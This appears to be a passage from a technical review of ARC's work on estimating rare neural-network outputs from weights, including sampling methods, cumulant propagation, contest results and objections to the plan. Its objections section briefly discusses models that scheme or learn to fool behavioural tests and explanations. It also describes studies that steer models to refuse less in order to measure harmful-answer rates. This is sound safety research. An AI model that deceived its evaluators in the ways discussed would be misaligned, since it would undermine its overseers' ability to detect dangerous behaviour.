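Both importance-sampling methods had lower losses than Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which recombines parts of sampled activations as if they were independent. QLD beat Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. ARC reports that GLD was barely better than giving every token the same probability, chosen optimally.

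That is a low bar. If the targets were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, the best constant guess would be about $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$, with an average loss of about 2.4. Noise in the reference cannot explain a loss that large, because it would add only around 0.1 to a perfect estimator's loss, even on the rarest tokens. Plain sampling scores about the same as a constant because nearly all its estimates are zero and the correction maps every zero to the same number.

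Of the two importance-sampling methods, ITGIS, which reweights each token separately, did better on smaller models, and MHIS, which takes a random walk through whole inputs, did better on larger ones. ARC attributes this to larger models being less linear and responding more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS cannot represent. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only three small models, and the scores varied a fair amount between input distributions.

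### Scoring without the correction

Parulekar and Liu reused the same eight distributions and measured probabilities but scored the raw estimates. The two importance-sampling methods then did badly on the rarest tokens, often returning zero. QLD did not return zeros, but its overestimates were largest for these tokens.

To compare methods that return zero, Parulekar and Liu designed a family of losses with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. One setting gives the Itakura–Saito loss, apart from a small shift that keeps the loss finite at zero. Another is symmetric, and (ignoring the shift) an estimate that is wrong by a factor of $m$ in either direction costs

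$$2\left(\sqrt m + \frac{1}{\sqrt m} - 2\right).$$

The penalty for a tenfold error is about 3.0 whether the estimate is too high or too low. With Parulekar and Liu's shift, the penalty for an estimate of zero is about 30 for a token with probability $10^{-9}$.

They also added a new estimator, GA-AMLS, which splits the rare event into a series of less rare ones. It scores an activation vector by how far the target's logit is above or below its strongest rival, and the target wins when this score reaches zero. The estimator works as follows:

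1. Fit a distribution to activations from ordinary runs and start with a population of activation vectors.
2. Set a threshold from the population's current scores and record the fraction of vectors that reach it.
3. Discard the vectors below the threshold and copy the survivors.
4. Move the copies around at random, following the fitted distribution but never letting a score fall below the threshold.
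5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the recorded fractions.

If a tenth of the vectors pass each of seven thresholds, the estimate is $10^{-7}$. The method never has to find a real input that produces the target.

Under the symmetric loss, GA-AMLS beat all the older methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. Under the losses that penalize underestimates heavily, QLD beat GA-AMLS. QLD's estimates were less accurate overall, but they erred toward overestimation, which these losses penalize less. A developer estimating the risk of a catastrophe may well prefer overestimates, unless they cause so many false alarms that the estimate becomes useless.

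GA-AMLS still assumes independence. It whitens the activations, as QLD does, and then models each coordinate separately with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The heavier tails matter, because when Parulekar and Liu tried a Gaussian instead, the loss during tuning was typically five times higher. But the coordinates can still be dependent, and they traced some severe underestimates, most visibly for the hexadecimal inputs, to a mismatch between the fitted tails and the real ones. As with QLD, more computation would not remove that error.

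### When a search can find the event

The benchmark favours importance sampling, which works only if it finds inputs that produce the target token. Wu and Hilton could include a token only if it had been the model's top output several times in 4.3 billion random runs, so such inputs existed for every target and were not vanishingly rare. Gradients also helped the search choose which input tokens to try.

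ARC's example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input has neither advantage, and a search can fail even if the hash event is not extremely rare. Suppose the event is that the first 29 bits of the hash are all zero. Its probability is $2^{-29}$, or $1.9 \times 10^{-9}$, which is within the benchmark's range, and 4.3 billion random inputs would contain about eight hits. But near misses don't help locate a hit, so a search with 65,536 runs would have only about one chance in 8,000 of finding one. Importance sampling would nearly always return zero, while treating the output as random gives the probability without running the model.

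No ordinary language model behaves like a hash function throughout, so the example shows only that finding an event can be much harder than estimating its probability. In practice, it matters more how quickly the search gets harder as models grow. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues sped up MHIS by using a quick gradient test to discard unpromising changes before running the model on them. This cut the running time on the one-layer model by 16.4 percent with similar accuracy. On GPT-2, a larger model that OpenAI released in 2019, both versions gave estimates far from the truth. Cao and colleagues suspect, but did not confirm, that the random walk rarely reached the rare event within the same limit of $2^{16}$ calls. The result suggests that importance sampling may not work as well on large models as it did on the small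 ones.

ARC also points out that its two importance-sampling methods are fairly simple and that more advanced samplers might have done better. It did not try any because it was more interested in methods that do not depend on a search.

### Training a model to lower the estimate

One reason for that interest is what happens when developers train a model to make the estimated risk smaller. With importance sampling, the estimate is an average over sampled inputs $x_i$, each with weight $p(x_i)/q(x_i)$. To train on it, we have to replace the yes-or-no test by a smooth score $h_\theta(x)$, such as the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the target. The gradient of the estimate is then

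$$\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, \nabla_\theta\, h_\theta(x_i).$$

Almost all of this comes from inputs that produce the bad output or come close to it. Training therefore consists of finding these inputs and teaching the model to respond differently to them, which is adversarial training with a particular set of weights. If the search finds none, the gradient is close to zero and the model hardly changes.

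Activation extrapolation gives a gradient even when no bad input has been found. In the GLD example with a mean gap of $-10$ and a standard deviation of 2, the estimate was $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. Training could lower this estimate by making the target less competitive on ordinary inputs, which might also make the target less likely on inputs nobody has found.

However, training a model to lower the estimate might leave a rare trigger untouched. Reducing the standard deviation from 2 to 1.8 lowers the estimate about twentyfold, and training could do this by making only the ordinary responses more uniform. An estimator that is accurate on an untrained model could therefore become inaccurate once developers optimize against it. Wu and Hilton's comparison did not include any training, so it provides no evidence on how serious this problem would be.

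ARC compares its approach to latent adversarial training, which looks for changes to a model's internal activations that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to resist them. Neither approach needs an actual input that causes the bad behaviour. Latent adversarial training corresponds roughly to modelling the activations as the observed ones plus Gaussian noise.

### From single tokens to whole responses

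The benchmark is very different from the failures that worry ARC. Its inputs are independently drawn tokens, whereas the tokens in real text depend heavily on one another. ITGIS requires this independence, which also makes MHIS easier to run. The events are single output tokens, and ARC concedes that developers could block a dangerous token with a filter. Dangerous behaviour would more likely involve a long response or a series of actions. Such events can still be defined formally. For example, ARC suggests counting code as buggy if GPT-4, asked whether it contains bugs, ends its answer with "YES".

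Most of the newer work studies whole responses. It usually also fixes the prompt, so that the randomness comes from sampling the answers, and estimates how often those answers are harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, shows that testing one answer per prompt can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B, a safety-trained open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, choosing the most likely token at every step. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

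To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its activations to make it refuse less. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and reweighted them by how likely the original model was to write the same words. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around $10^{-4}$.

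Some of the reported estimates are much smaller, such as $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for one request to the model Phi-4. A harmless-looking rewording of that request raised the estimate to $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$. The 10,000-sample reference runs are too small to check the first number, and the comparison left out requests for which those runs produced no harmful answer. An estimate that low could mean that harmful answers are extremely rare, or that the unsafe version rarely gives the original model's most likely harmful answers. The large effect of rewording is easier to trust, because ordinary sampling from the riskiest rewordings did produce harmful answers.

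*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) used a random walk, as MHIS does, but changed the response instead of the prompt. The model, TinyStories-8M, writes simple children's stories, and the rare event is a story with an unusually high reading age. At each step, the method cuts the current story at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the result so that harder texts come up more often than normal. Combining walks that favor harder texts to different degrees, and correcting for that bias, gives the original distribution.

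With about 400 million generated tokens, this method estimated probability densities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could detect with the same number of tokens. Nobody knows the true values that far out, so Dorman and colleagues checked whether the estimates converged as the walks got longer. Some estimates in the tails changed by nearly their own size when the walks doubled in length, which suggests that they are accurate only to roughly an order of magnitude. Many of the extreme stories were gibberish in which the model repeats one syllable dozens of times.

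Reading age rises gradually, so it shows whether the walk is getting closer. A catastrophe detector that outputs only yes or no gives no such guidance, and Dorman and colleagues note that rare yes-or-no properties need a smoother substitute. The ideal guide would be the probability, at each point in a response, that the event will still happen. But as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, at the start of the response this is exactly the number to be estimated. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a guide that needs less computation, taken from the model's internal activations. They generate text only with the original model, and regularly shift sampling towards unfinished responses that look more likely to end in the event.

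Another approach mixes the original model's logits with those of a less safe version, measures how often each mixture complies with a harmful request, and extrapolates the trend to the original model alone. Suppose the compliance rate is 10 percent when the original has 60 percent of the weight and 1 percent when it has 70 percent. If the rate keeps falling tenfold with each further 10 points, the original model alone complies about once in 100,000 attempts. In one test on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this method needed up to 30 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling. The test measured only how well the estimates separated requests the model sometimes complied with from those it never complied with in 100,000 attempts, so it is weaker evidence that the probabilities are accurate. The trend is also only an observed pattern, and extrapolating it could miss a failure that the original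 model is prone to and the less safe version is not.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest models and comes closest to Wu and Hilton's setting, in which random prompts come from a formally specified distribution. Its method converts a list of random Gaussian numbers into a 40-token prompt using the vocabulary of a small open model. It then moves towards the rare event through a series of thresholds, as GA-AMLS does, but using complete responses. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the paper estimates a probability of $3.35 \times 10^{-4}$ that a response would reach 20,000 tokens. The estimate took 3,700 queries, and ordinary sampling with that many queries would produce about one such response on average.

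These probabilities depend heavily on the artificial prompts. Generating the prompts with a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the estimates as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as failure rates in real use. They checked four cases against ordinary sampling and found good agreement, but they make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

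All of these methods run the language model on samples. Nobody appears to have published a test that propagates third- or higher-order cumulants through a transformer. The closest attempt is Wu's covariance propagation, which performed poorly on the small models used here. Propagating higher-order cumulants would take more computation, and it would also need new propagation rules, because the published algorithm for wide networks handles only weight matrices and functions that act on one neuron at a time. A transformer's attention layers multiply activations by one another, and its normalization layers divide by a quantity that depends on the input.

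## Do the estimates work on trained networks?

Nobody appears to have shown that cumulant propagation beats sampling on a trained network. The accuracy theorems assume independent random weights, but training makes them depend on one another. A few researchers have trained small networks to minimize a loss estimated from the weights, with mixed results. ARC hopes to extend the method by giving the estimator information about how training shaped the weights, but it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case.

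### Why the guarantee lapses

The guarantee for random networks relies on cancellation. At width 256, the third cumulant of a pre-activation is a sum of about 2.8 million products of weights and earlier cumulants, one for each set of three different neurons. If these products are similar in size and have random signs, their sum is typically about 1,700 times smaller than if they all had the same sign.

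Training can weaken this cancellation, because it adjusts each layer's weights to suit the activations that reach it. If 50.5 percent of the products are positive instead of 50 percent, the total is about 17 times its typical random size. The fourth cumulant involves about 175 million products for different sets of four neurons, so the same imbalance makes its total about 130 times the typical random size. A slight imbalance can therefore most enlarge the high-order cumulants, which a low-order summary omits. A neuron has only 256 incoming weights, so training cannot choose all these signs independently. It may enlarge only a few cumulants, though these can matter a great deal.

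Training can also concentrate a neuron's weights on a few inputs. A pre-activation that sums 256 independent ReLU outputs with random Gaussian weights has an excess kurtosis of about 0.03. If only four of the weights matter and they are equal in size, the excess kurtosis is 0.6, and the Gaussian approximation is much worse.

The proof for random weights also needs each weight matrix to be independent of the errors in the estimates so far. Trained weights depend on the earlier layers and could amplify those errors. Wu and colleagues conclude that their method would not work well throughout training, though it might work early on, while the weights are still close to random.

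### Training on an estimated loss

Propagation gives the estimated loss as a differentiable function of the weights, so gradient descent can minimize it directly. According to Wu and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues (2022) trained small networks this way in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*. One of their tasks used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They described each class of inputs by its own cumulants, so the network learned from a statistical summary of all the sevens, for example, instead of individual images. Their implementation concentrated on means and covariances. This kind of experiment tests whether these statistics contain enough information to learn the task, not whether propagation estimates the loss more accurately than sampling.

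Wright and colleagues have also applied covariance propagation to trained networks, as have Kuang and Lin. But Kuang and Lin compared different covariance formulas with one another on eleven small data sets, so their comparison does not settle that question either.

The most favourable result comes from Wu's thesis, for small recurrent networks trained on an algorithmic task. Recurrent networks read their input one item at a time and apply the same weights at every step. Wu wanted to maximize accuracy, the fraction of inputs the network answers correctly. Ordinary gradient descent cannot do this directly, because a tiny change in the weights almost never changes the answer to any sampled input.

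For example, suppose a classifier answers "yes" when a standard Gaussian input exceeds $b = 0.5$, while the correct threshold is 0. It is wrong on the 19 percent of inputs between 0 and 0.5. On any finite sample, a small enough change in $b$ leaves every answer the same, so the gradient of the accuracy is zero. But over the whole distribution the accuracy is $1.5 - G(b)$, whose slope at 0.5 is $-0.35$, so gradient descent would correctly lower $b$.

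The usual solution is to train on cross-entropy, a smooth score that rewards the network for giving the right answer a high probability. Wu instead estimated the accuracy from the weights, with one exact method and one approximate method, and trained on that estimate. The resulting networks were often more accurate than those trained on cross-entropy, but the networks were tiny, and the task was one where sampling gives no gradient at all.

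Wu and colleagues ran a more direct comparison in 2026. They trained "student" networks of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" network of width 16, all with four hidden layers. One student learned from a propagated estimate of the loss and another from stochastic gradient descent, the usual method based on sampled inputs. The two methods used a similar number of FLOPs per step. Wu and colleagues report that propagation worked well but was slightly less efficient than stochastic gradient descent, and suggest this may be because its guarantees do not cover partly trained networks.

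The two methods also make different kinds of error. Sampling gives noisy gradients that are right on average, so the errors partly cancel over many steps. A propagated gradient has the same error every time it is computed at given weights. Training with propagated gradients can therefore settle where the estimated loss is lowest, even if the true loss is lower elsewhere.

The student's small width makes the result hard to interpret. Its ratio of depth to width is 1/2, four times the ratio at which sampling beat propagation in the first phase of ARC's contest. Propagation might therefore have done poorly even if the student's weights had stayed random. Testing a much wider student would show how much of the shortfall comes from training.

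### Very small trained networks

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a sequence of random Gaussian numbers and report the position of the second-largest. Their accuracy is the average of a 0/1 test, so estimating it from the weights is the same kind of problem as before. ARC's researchers analysed three of these networks by hand, without using cumulant propagation:

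| Parameters | Sequence length | Accuracy | Best estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | does not match sampling |

The smallest network compares two numbers. Its answer depends on the sign of a function that is linear on each of several wedges of the plane, and in most wedges the answer is always right. In two of them, the boundary between the two answers is slightly off the correct diagonal, because two coefficients differ by about 1 part in 2,048. The angles between the boundary and the diagonal add up to about $1/2{,}048$ radians out of $2\pi$, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to detect errors that rare.

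The number of linear regions can grow exponentially with sequence length, so checking every one soon becomes impossible. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. A single estimate could be accurate by luck, so they judged the method by its average squared error over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights.

The researchers identified what some of the 16 hidden neurons do in the 432-parameter network. One stores approximately the largest number before the most recent one, and others depend on the largest number when one particular position is left out. These neurons help with the task because, when the position left out holds the largest number, the largest of the rest is the second-largest overall. But most of the remaining neurons have dense connections that the researchers could not interpret, and they could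 not turn their partial understanding into a competitive estimate.

Sampling is hard to match even for this network. One run takes about 6,000 operations, so 10,000 runs take well under a second on a laptop and measure the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling by working from the weights.

In the comments on Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), a contest entrant claimed to have solved the 432-parameter network with code that is still private. The entrant calculated an accuracy of 0.953019 and reported that sampling gave exactly the same figure. This match is suspicious because a sampling estimate from a million runs would typically be off by 0.0002. The calculation may have sorted the errors in the same sample instead of predicting them from the weights. In the same discussion, Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet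 explain even the simplest networks.

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) nevertheless expects that a good estimate from the weights always exists. In 2025 it conjectured that a mechanistic estimator with suitable advice can always do at least as well as sampling, which it calls the "matching sampling principle". ARC's working rule is that such an estimator should never assume that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones.

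Suppose an analysis of a circuit with $n$ input bits suggests an average output of 0, but the circuit outputs 1 on all of the first hundred inputs tried. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only the hundred inputs it has checked and estimate $100/2^n$. If the circuit always outputs 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator would need that explanation to get the right answer.

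ARC illustrates why such explanations should exist with a circuit that has 100 input bits. A simple calculation gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a difference that around 10,000 samples would reveal. If the outputs were unrelated coin flips, their average over all $2^{100}$ inputs would be far closer to 0.5, so something must cause the gap. Perhaps different parts of the circuit are correlated because they use the same inputs, in which case the advice can specify the correlation. Or perhaps only 10 of the 100 bits affect the output. An average of 0.49 over the 1,024 possible settings of those bits could easily occur by chance, and an estimator advised that only those bits matter can check every setting.

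The formal version has to stop the advice from simply containing the answer. ARC does this by giving the network two inputs, a random context $c$ and an ordinary random input $x$. The advice $\pi$ can be at most proportional in length to the network's weights $\theta$, and it must be fixed before anyone chooses $c$. The estimator $\mathbb{G}$ has about as much time as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network $M_\theta$, and must achieve

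$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average squared error of Monte Carlo sampling with the same number of runs. Random networks are the special case where the weights are the context and there is no advice. Wu and colleagues already prove a version of that case in their first theorem.

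The principle would also cover more sophisticated samplers. A sampler is a program that takes a list of random numbers as input, so a mechanistic estimator could estimate the sampler's average output instead of the network's. In general, ARC claims only that mechanistic estimators can match sampling, because some functions have no structure to exploit. It expects them to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

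Good advice is useful in practice only if someone can find it. A stronger version of the conjecture adds an explaining algorithm to do this. It runs alongside training, with access to the same random choices, and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If it took as long as training, it would double the total computation, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

### What the advice might contain

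The simplest advice would be a list of cumulants to track, as in the 2022 algorithm. The Alignment Research Center suggests updating the advice slightly after every training step. It compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and this update to the inductive step.

A more ambitious idea is to split the weights into a structured part and a random part. For example, suppose training has added a simple pattern to a random $256 \times 256$ matrix, so that the weights are

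$$W_{ij} = R_{ij} + u_i v_j,$$

where $R$ is still random. The pattern takes 512 numbers to describe, compared with 65,536 for the whole matrix. It affects the next layer only through the single combination $\sum_j v_j X_j$ of the incoming activations. An estimator with $u$ and $v$ as advice could track the high-order cumulants of that one combination and treat the rest of the matrix as random, without storing millions of cumulants.

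Real training probably leaves more complicated patterns. The general proposal is to find a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* expresses a similar hope, that a learned network can be treated as a random instance of a more complex architecture. Such a description compresses the network, because it specifies the structure briefly and leaves only the random details to fill in.

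The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely determine the final network, but recreating the network from them requires repeating all the training. The advice might therefore consist of a series of programs, each longer but faster than the last.

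ARC has worked out part of a simpler case, a network with one very wide hidden layer, random first-layer weights and trained second-layer weights. It does not expect cumulant propagation to work there, because for some choices of the second-layer weights, the largest cumulants are not the low-order ones. ARC instead approximates the network by a polynomial and supplies the coefficients as advice. These coefficients determine every cumulant of the output through an infinite sum of tensor products. In 2025, ARC believed that an algorithm could learn the coefficients during training, but it had not found an efficient way to approximate the sum in general.

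A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's later announcement suggested trying networks built entirely from such tensor operations, which might be easier to analyse after training than ReLU networks. ARC replied that it was already studying these sums as a separate problem, because harder cases seem to need them.

### Objections to the plan

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has itself found a problem with compressing the weights. A network could apply a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, to some of its own weights and then use the result. The result might have a simple structure, but a short description of it would not provide a quick way to recover the original weights, so the weights would still look random. ARC suggests compressing the function's output instead. This handles the example, but an explaining algorithm would still have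 to discover which intermediate result to compress.

Obfuscation is a broader threat. Most cryptographers believe a program can be rewritten so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its input-output behaviour. If a network's weights were obfuscated this well, no analysis of the finished weights would help. ARC proposes to avoid this by watching training and recording each structure as it forms. This could work for a developer who controls the training, but not for an outsider who has only the finished network.

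Advice could also be false, and the principle does not require the estimator to check it. ARC defends this with the example of a training algorithm that tries many random networks and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. The explaining algorithm can report that the average is unusual, but there may be no short proof. Requiring one would mean multiplying the estimator's allowed time by the number of parameters, which is 432 for the small recurrent network and a trillion for a very large language model. ARC therefore prefers to rely on the explaining algorithm's average accuracy.

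In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, Matolcsi (2025) objects that nobody knows how to decide what an explanation should include. Matolcsi worked at ARC until January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plan. A network has countless behaviours that don't affect its training performance, and a tendency to scheme could be one of them. The explanation would have to include the scheming without using its limited space on all the others.

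In a 2026 reply, ARC rejects the idea of choosing. It now wants one explanation, roughly as large as the network, that covers everything the network has learned and lets the estimator answer typical questions about it. The estimator would handle unstructured details by using more computing time, and a very specific question might need extra advice. This removes the need to choose but makes the task harder, and ARC concedes that the plan now looks much more ambitious.

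Matolcsi also points out that some facts have no explanation inside the network. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because of the text it learned from. But if we let an explanation assume that fact, we might also let it assume "the model behaves well when asked", which is the claim we need to investigate. ARC answers that an explanation should assume only facts about the data, preferably simple ones. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple regularity, while the claim about good behaviour is about as complicated as the model itself. In an earlier exchange under Matolcsi's post, a member of ARC agreed that no realistic application to alignment could avoid this problem.

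Learning about the data also means using samples, which ARC otherwise tries to avoid. It considers this safe because nobody has optimized the world to look good to a model's developers, whereas training may have optimized the model that way. Sampling the data and then calculating can also be more accurate than sampling alone. For example, suppose inputs come from a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 0. Estimating the mean from the samples and then calculating the probability of exceeding 3 gives a squared error about 70 times smaller than counting how many samples exceed 3. The gain depends on the distribution being Gaussian.

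A commenter on Christiano's post also asked why a model that learns to fool behavioural tests would not learn to fool the explanation as well. Christiano replied that two models can behave identically on every training input and still work differently inside, so only a loss that depends on the internal workings can tell them apart. That makes deception harder, but he agrees that researchers would still have to check the method against a model trying to get a low loss. Another commenter called the plan a bet on P = NP, the conjecture that every problem with easily checked solutions is easy to solve. Christiano answered that the two are not really related. One difference is that the explaining algorithm can follow the training that produced the network, so it doesn't have to find an explanation from scratch.

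The least certain part of the plan is whether good explanations can be found efficiently. Christiano thinks it very likely that they exist, but sees a less than 50 percent chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He expects that if the plan fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

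## What do the errors show about correlations left unexplained?

When an estimate computed from the weights is wrong, the calculation may have missed a correlation, and in simple cases the size of that correlation can be worked out from the error. But errors also have other causes, and a small error doesn't prove understanding, because the effects of several missed correlations can cancel.

### Estimates that are open to revision

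*Formalizing the presumption of independence* starts from the way mathematicians guess at facts they can't prove. For example, they can estimate how often $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime for $x$ up to $N$. A random number in this range is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If we know of no relation between $x$ being prime and $x+2$ being prime, the natural guess is to multiply the two probabilities, which gives about $1/(\ln N)^2$.

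The estimate of how often $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime changes when we account for relations between them. If $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other known relations lower the estimate, leaving a net increase of about 30 percent over the estimate that assumes independence. For $x$ and $x+1$, assuming independence fails completely, because one of the two is always even.

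An estimate of this kind therefore reflects the correlations noticed so far, and it can be wrong either by chance or because it misses a correlation. For example, it predicts about one pair of primes that differ by 2 between 10,000 and 10,100, and finding none or two there would be ordinary luck. But it is not luck that 2 and 3 are the only consecutive numbers that are both prime, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime.

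In a small enough example, the error measures the missed correlation exactly. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* describes a circuit with three random input bits that outputs 1 when two of its intermediate gates differ. Treating everything as independent gives each gate a probability of 3/8 of being 1, so the estimated probability that they differ is $2 \times \tfrac38 \times \tfrac58 = \tfrac{30}{64}$. The true probability is $\tfrac{16}{64}$, because the gates share an input and tend to have the same value. If 3/8 is right for each gate, the error of $\tfrac{14}{64}$ is exactly twice their covariance, so the covariance is $\tfrac{7}{64}$.

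### A correlation that no pair reveals

Covariances would fix the estimate for that circuit, but not in every case. The earlier example of two independent fair random signs, $X$ and $Y$, and their product $Z = XY$ shows why. Every pair is uncorrelated, but all three signs are $+1$ whenever $X$ and $Y$ both are, which has probability 1/4.

To estimate this probability from cumulants, write the 0/1 test for three plus signs as $(1+X)(1+Y)(1+Z)/8$ and take the average:

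$$P(\text{all } +1) = \tfrac18\big(1 + \mathbb{E}[X] + \mathbb{E}[Y] + \mathbb{E}[Z] + \mathbb{E}[XY] + \mathbb{E}[XZ] + \mathbb{E}[YZ] + \mathbb{E}[XYZ]\big).$$

$X$, $Y$ and $Z$ all have mean zero, and so do their pairwise products. An estimator that tracks only means and covariances also sets $\mathbb{E}[XYZ]$ to zero and gets 1/8, half the true value. The third cumulant is 1, and including it gives exactly 1/4.

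The probability that the three signs are equal is the probability of three plus signs plus the probability of three minus signs. The expansion for three minus signs is the same as for three plus signs but with the odd terms negated, so $\mathbb{E}[XYZ]$ cancels when the two are added. Tracking covariances therefore gives $\tfrac18 + \tfrac18 = \tfrac14$, which is exactly right, even though both estimates of $\tfrac18$ are wrong. Three plus signs have probability $\tfrac14$, and three minus signs never occur.

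Someone who learned the true probability of three plus signs and corrected only that half of the estimate would get $\tfrac14 + \tfrac18 = \tfrac38$, replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. Something similar happened to estimators in ARC's contest.

### Errors with other causes

Truncating a series can make an estimate wrong even when the estimator has every relevant correlation. In the two-neuron network, for example, the leading term alone gave too low a covariance, although the input correlation was exact.

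In the contest's first networks, which had 32 layers of 256 neurons, this kind of error hardly mattered. *Measuring the Ceiling of a Method Class* (trim_qewas, 2026) replaced the truncated covariance series with numerical integration, which improved accuracy by a factor of only 1.001. Another entrant's write-up, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, describes three attempts to refine the covariance formula for the ReLU, including one that used a theoretically exact formula. None did better than the crude product of slopes.

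Noise in the reference value is another possible cause. The contest's reference averages come from a billion runs per network, and the companion volume *The Compendium* (trim_qewas, 2026) estimates their noise at about $5 \times 10^{-11}$. That is negligible beside errors of $10^{-6}$, but it matters when optimizing against a fixed reference. trim_qewas used gradient descent to alter a network's weights so that many neurons stopped switching between on and off. The estimator's error against the reference used in the search fell to $2.6 \times 10^{-14}$, which is smaller than the noise, so the search must have overfit that reference. The error against a fresh reference was $7.1 \times 10^{-9}$.

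Even that is 232 times smaller than the original error. This makes sense because a network in which no neuron switches on or off is linear, and covariance propagation is exact for linear networks. The result suggests that most of the error comes from neurons that are on for some inputs and off for others.

It is also hard to tell from the output error where it arose. trim_qewas found that in deep layers, about 95 percent of the error after each layer is carried forward from the previous one. In one test, trim_qewas measured the error that the formula for the means makes in a single layer given exact inputs, then corrected for it at every layer. The typical error in the final means fell only from 0.48 to 0.40 percent. By the second layer the estimates have drifted from the true values, so a correction measured at the true values no longer fits. Missed correlations may cause this drift, but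 they can't be identified from the final error.

trim_qewas obtained more direct evidence by recording activations from many runs and shuffling each neuron's values among the runs, independently of the other neurons. This keeps each neuron's distribution but destroys all dependence between neurons. In the last layer, the excess kurtosis of the weighted sums fell from 0.395 to 0.014, so about 96 percent of it came from dependence. In the second layer, it fell only from 0.038 to 0.028.

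Correlated Gaussian activations would have had no excess kurtosis, so the shuffling must have removed the joint fourth cumulants of different neurons, which covariance propagation sets to zero. These cumulants matter so much in deep layers because the 256 activations there vary along only about three independent directions. A weighted sum of the activations therefore behaves like a sum of three terms, which is too few for the central limit theorem to make it nearly Gaussian.

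### Supplying the true statistics

If an estimator's error comes from wrong covariances, giving it the right ones should remove the error. To test this, several contest entrants measured each layer's true statistics by sampling and inserted them into an estimator as it ran. This is useless as an estimation method, but it helps show where the error comes from.

Pepper inserted the true means and the true average products of pairs of activations at every layer. Together, these determine the covariances. The squared error fell about 26-fold, from $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$ to $8.1 \times 10^{-7}$. The baseline is a close variant of the submitted entry, whose error was $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$. Inserting only the true products reduced the error 3.3-fold, and inserting only the true means barely changed it.

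The two corrections probably depend on each other because a variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean. In the last layer, about 94 percent of the total mean square comes from the means. For example, if a neuron has a true mean of 1 and a variance of 0.06, and the estimator gets the variance right but puts the mean at 1.01, its estimate of the mean square is 1.0801. Correcting the mean to 1 without changing the mean square raises the implied variance to 0.0801, which is about a third too high.

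trim_qewas ran a similar test on 48 networks, refitting the estimator's overall constants for each case:

| True values inserted at every layer | Squared error compared with the original |
|---|---|
| covariances between different neurons | 1.15 times smaller |
| variances | 8.5 times larger |
| all variances and covariances | 1.10 times smaller |
| means, variances and covariances | 31 times smaller |

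Using the true variances made the answer much worse in the part of the entry that works from the weights. The entry blends that part with sampling, so its contest score worsened by only about 7 percent.

trim_qewas concludes that a tuned estimator is a balanced system of cancelling errors. The two-neuron network from earlier shows how such a balance can arise. Its last ReLU receives the difference of two activations, each with variance 0.341, whose covariance is 0.2185. The variance of the difference is $0.682 - 0.437 = 0.245$. If an estimator has all three numbers 10 percent too low, its variance for the difference is also 10 percent too low. Correcting only the two variances gives $0.682 - 0.393 = 0.289$, which is 18 percent too high.

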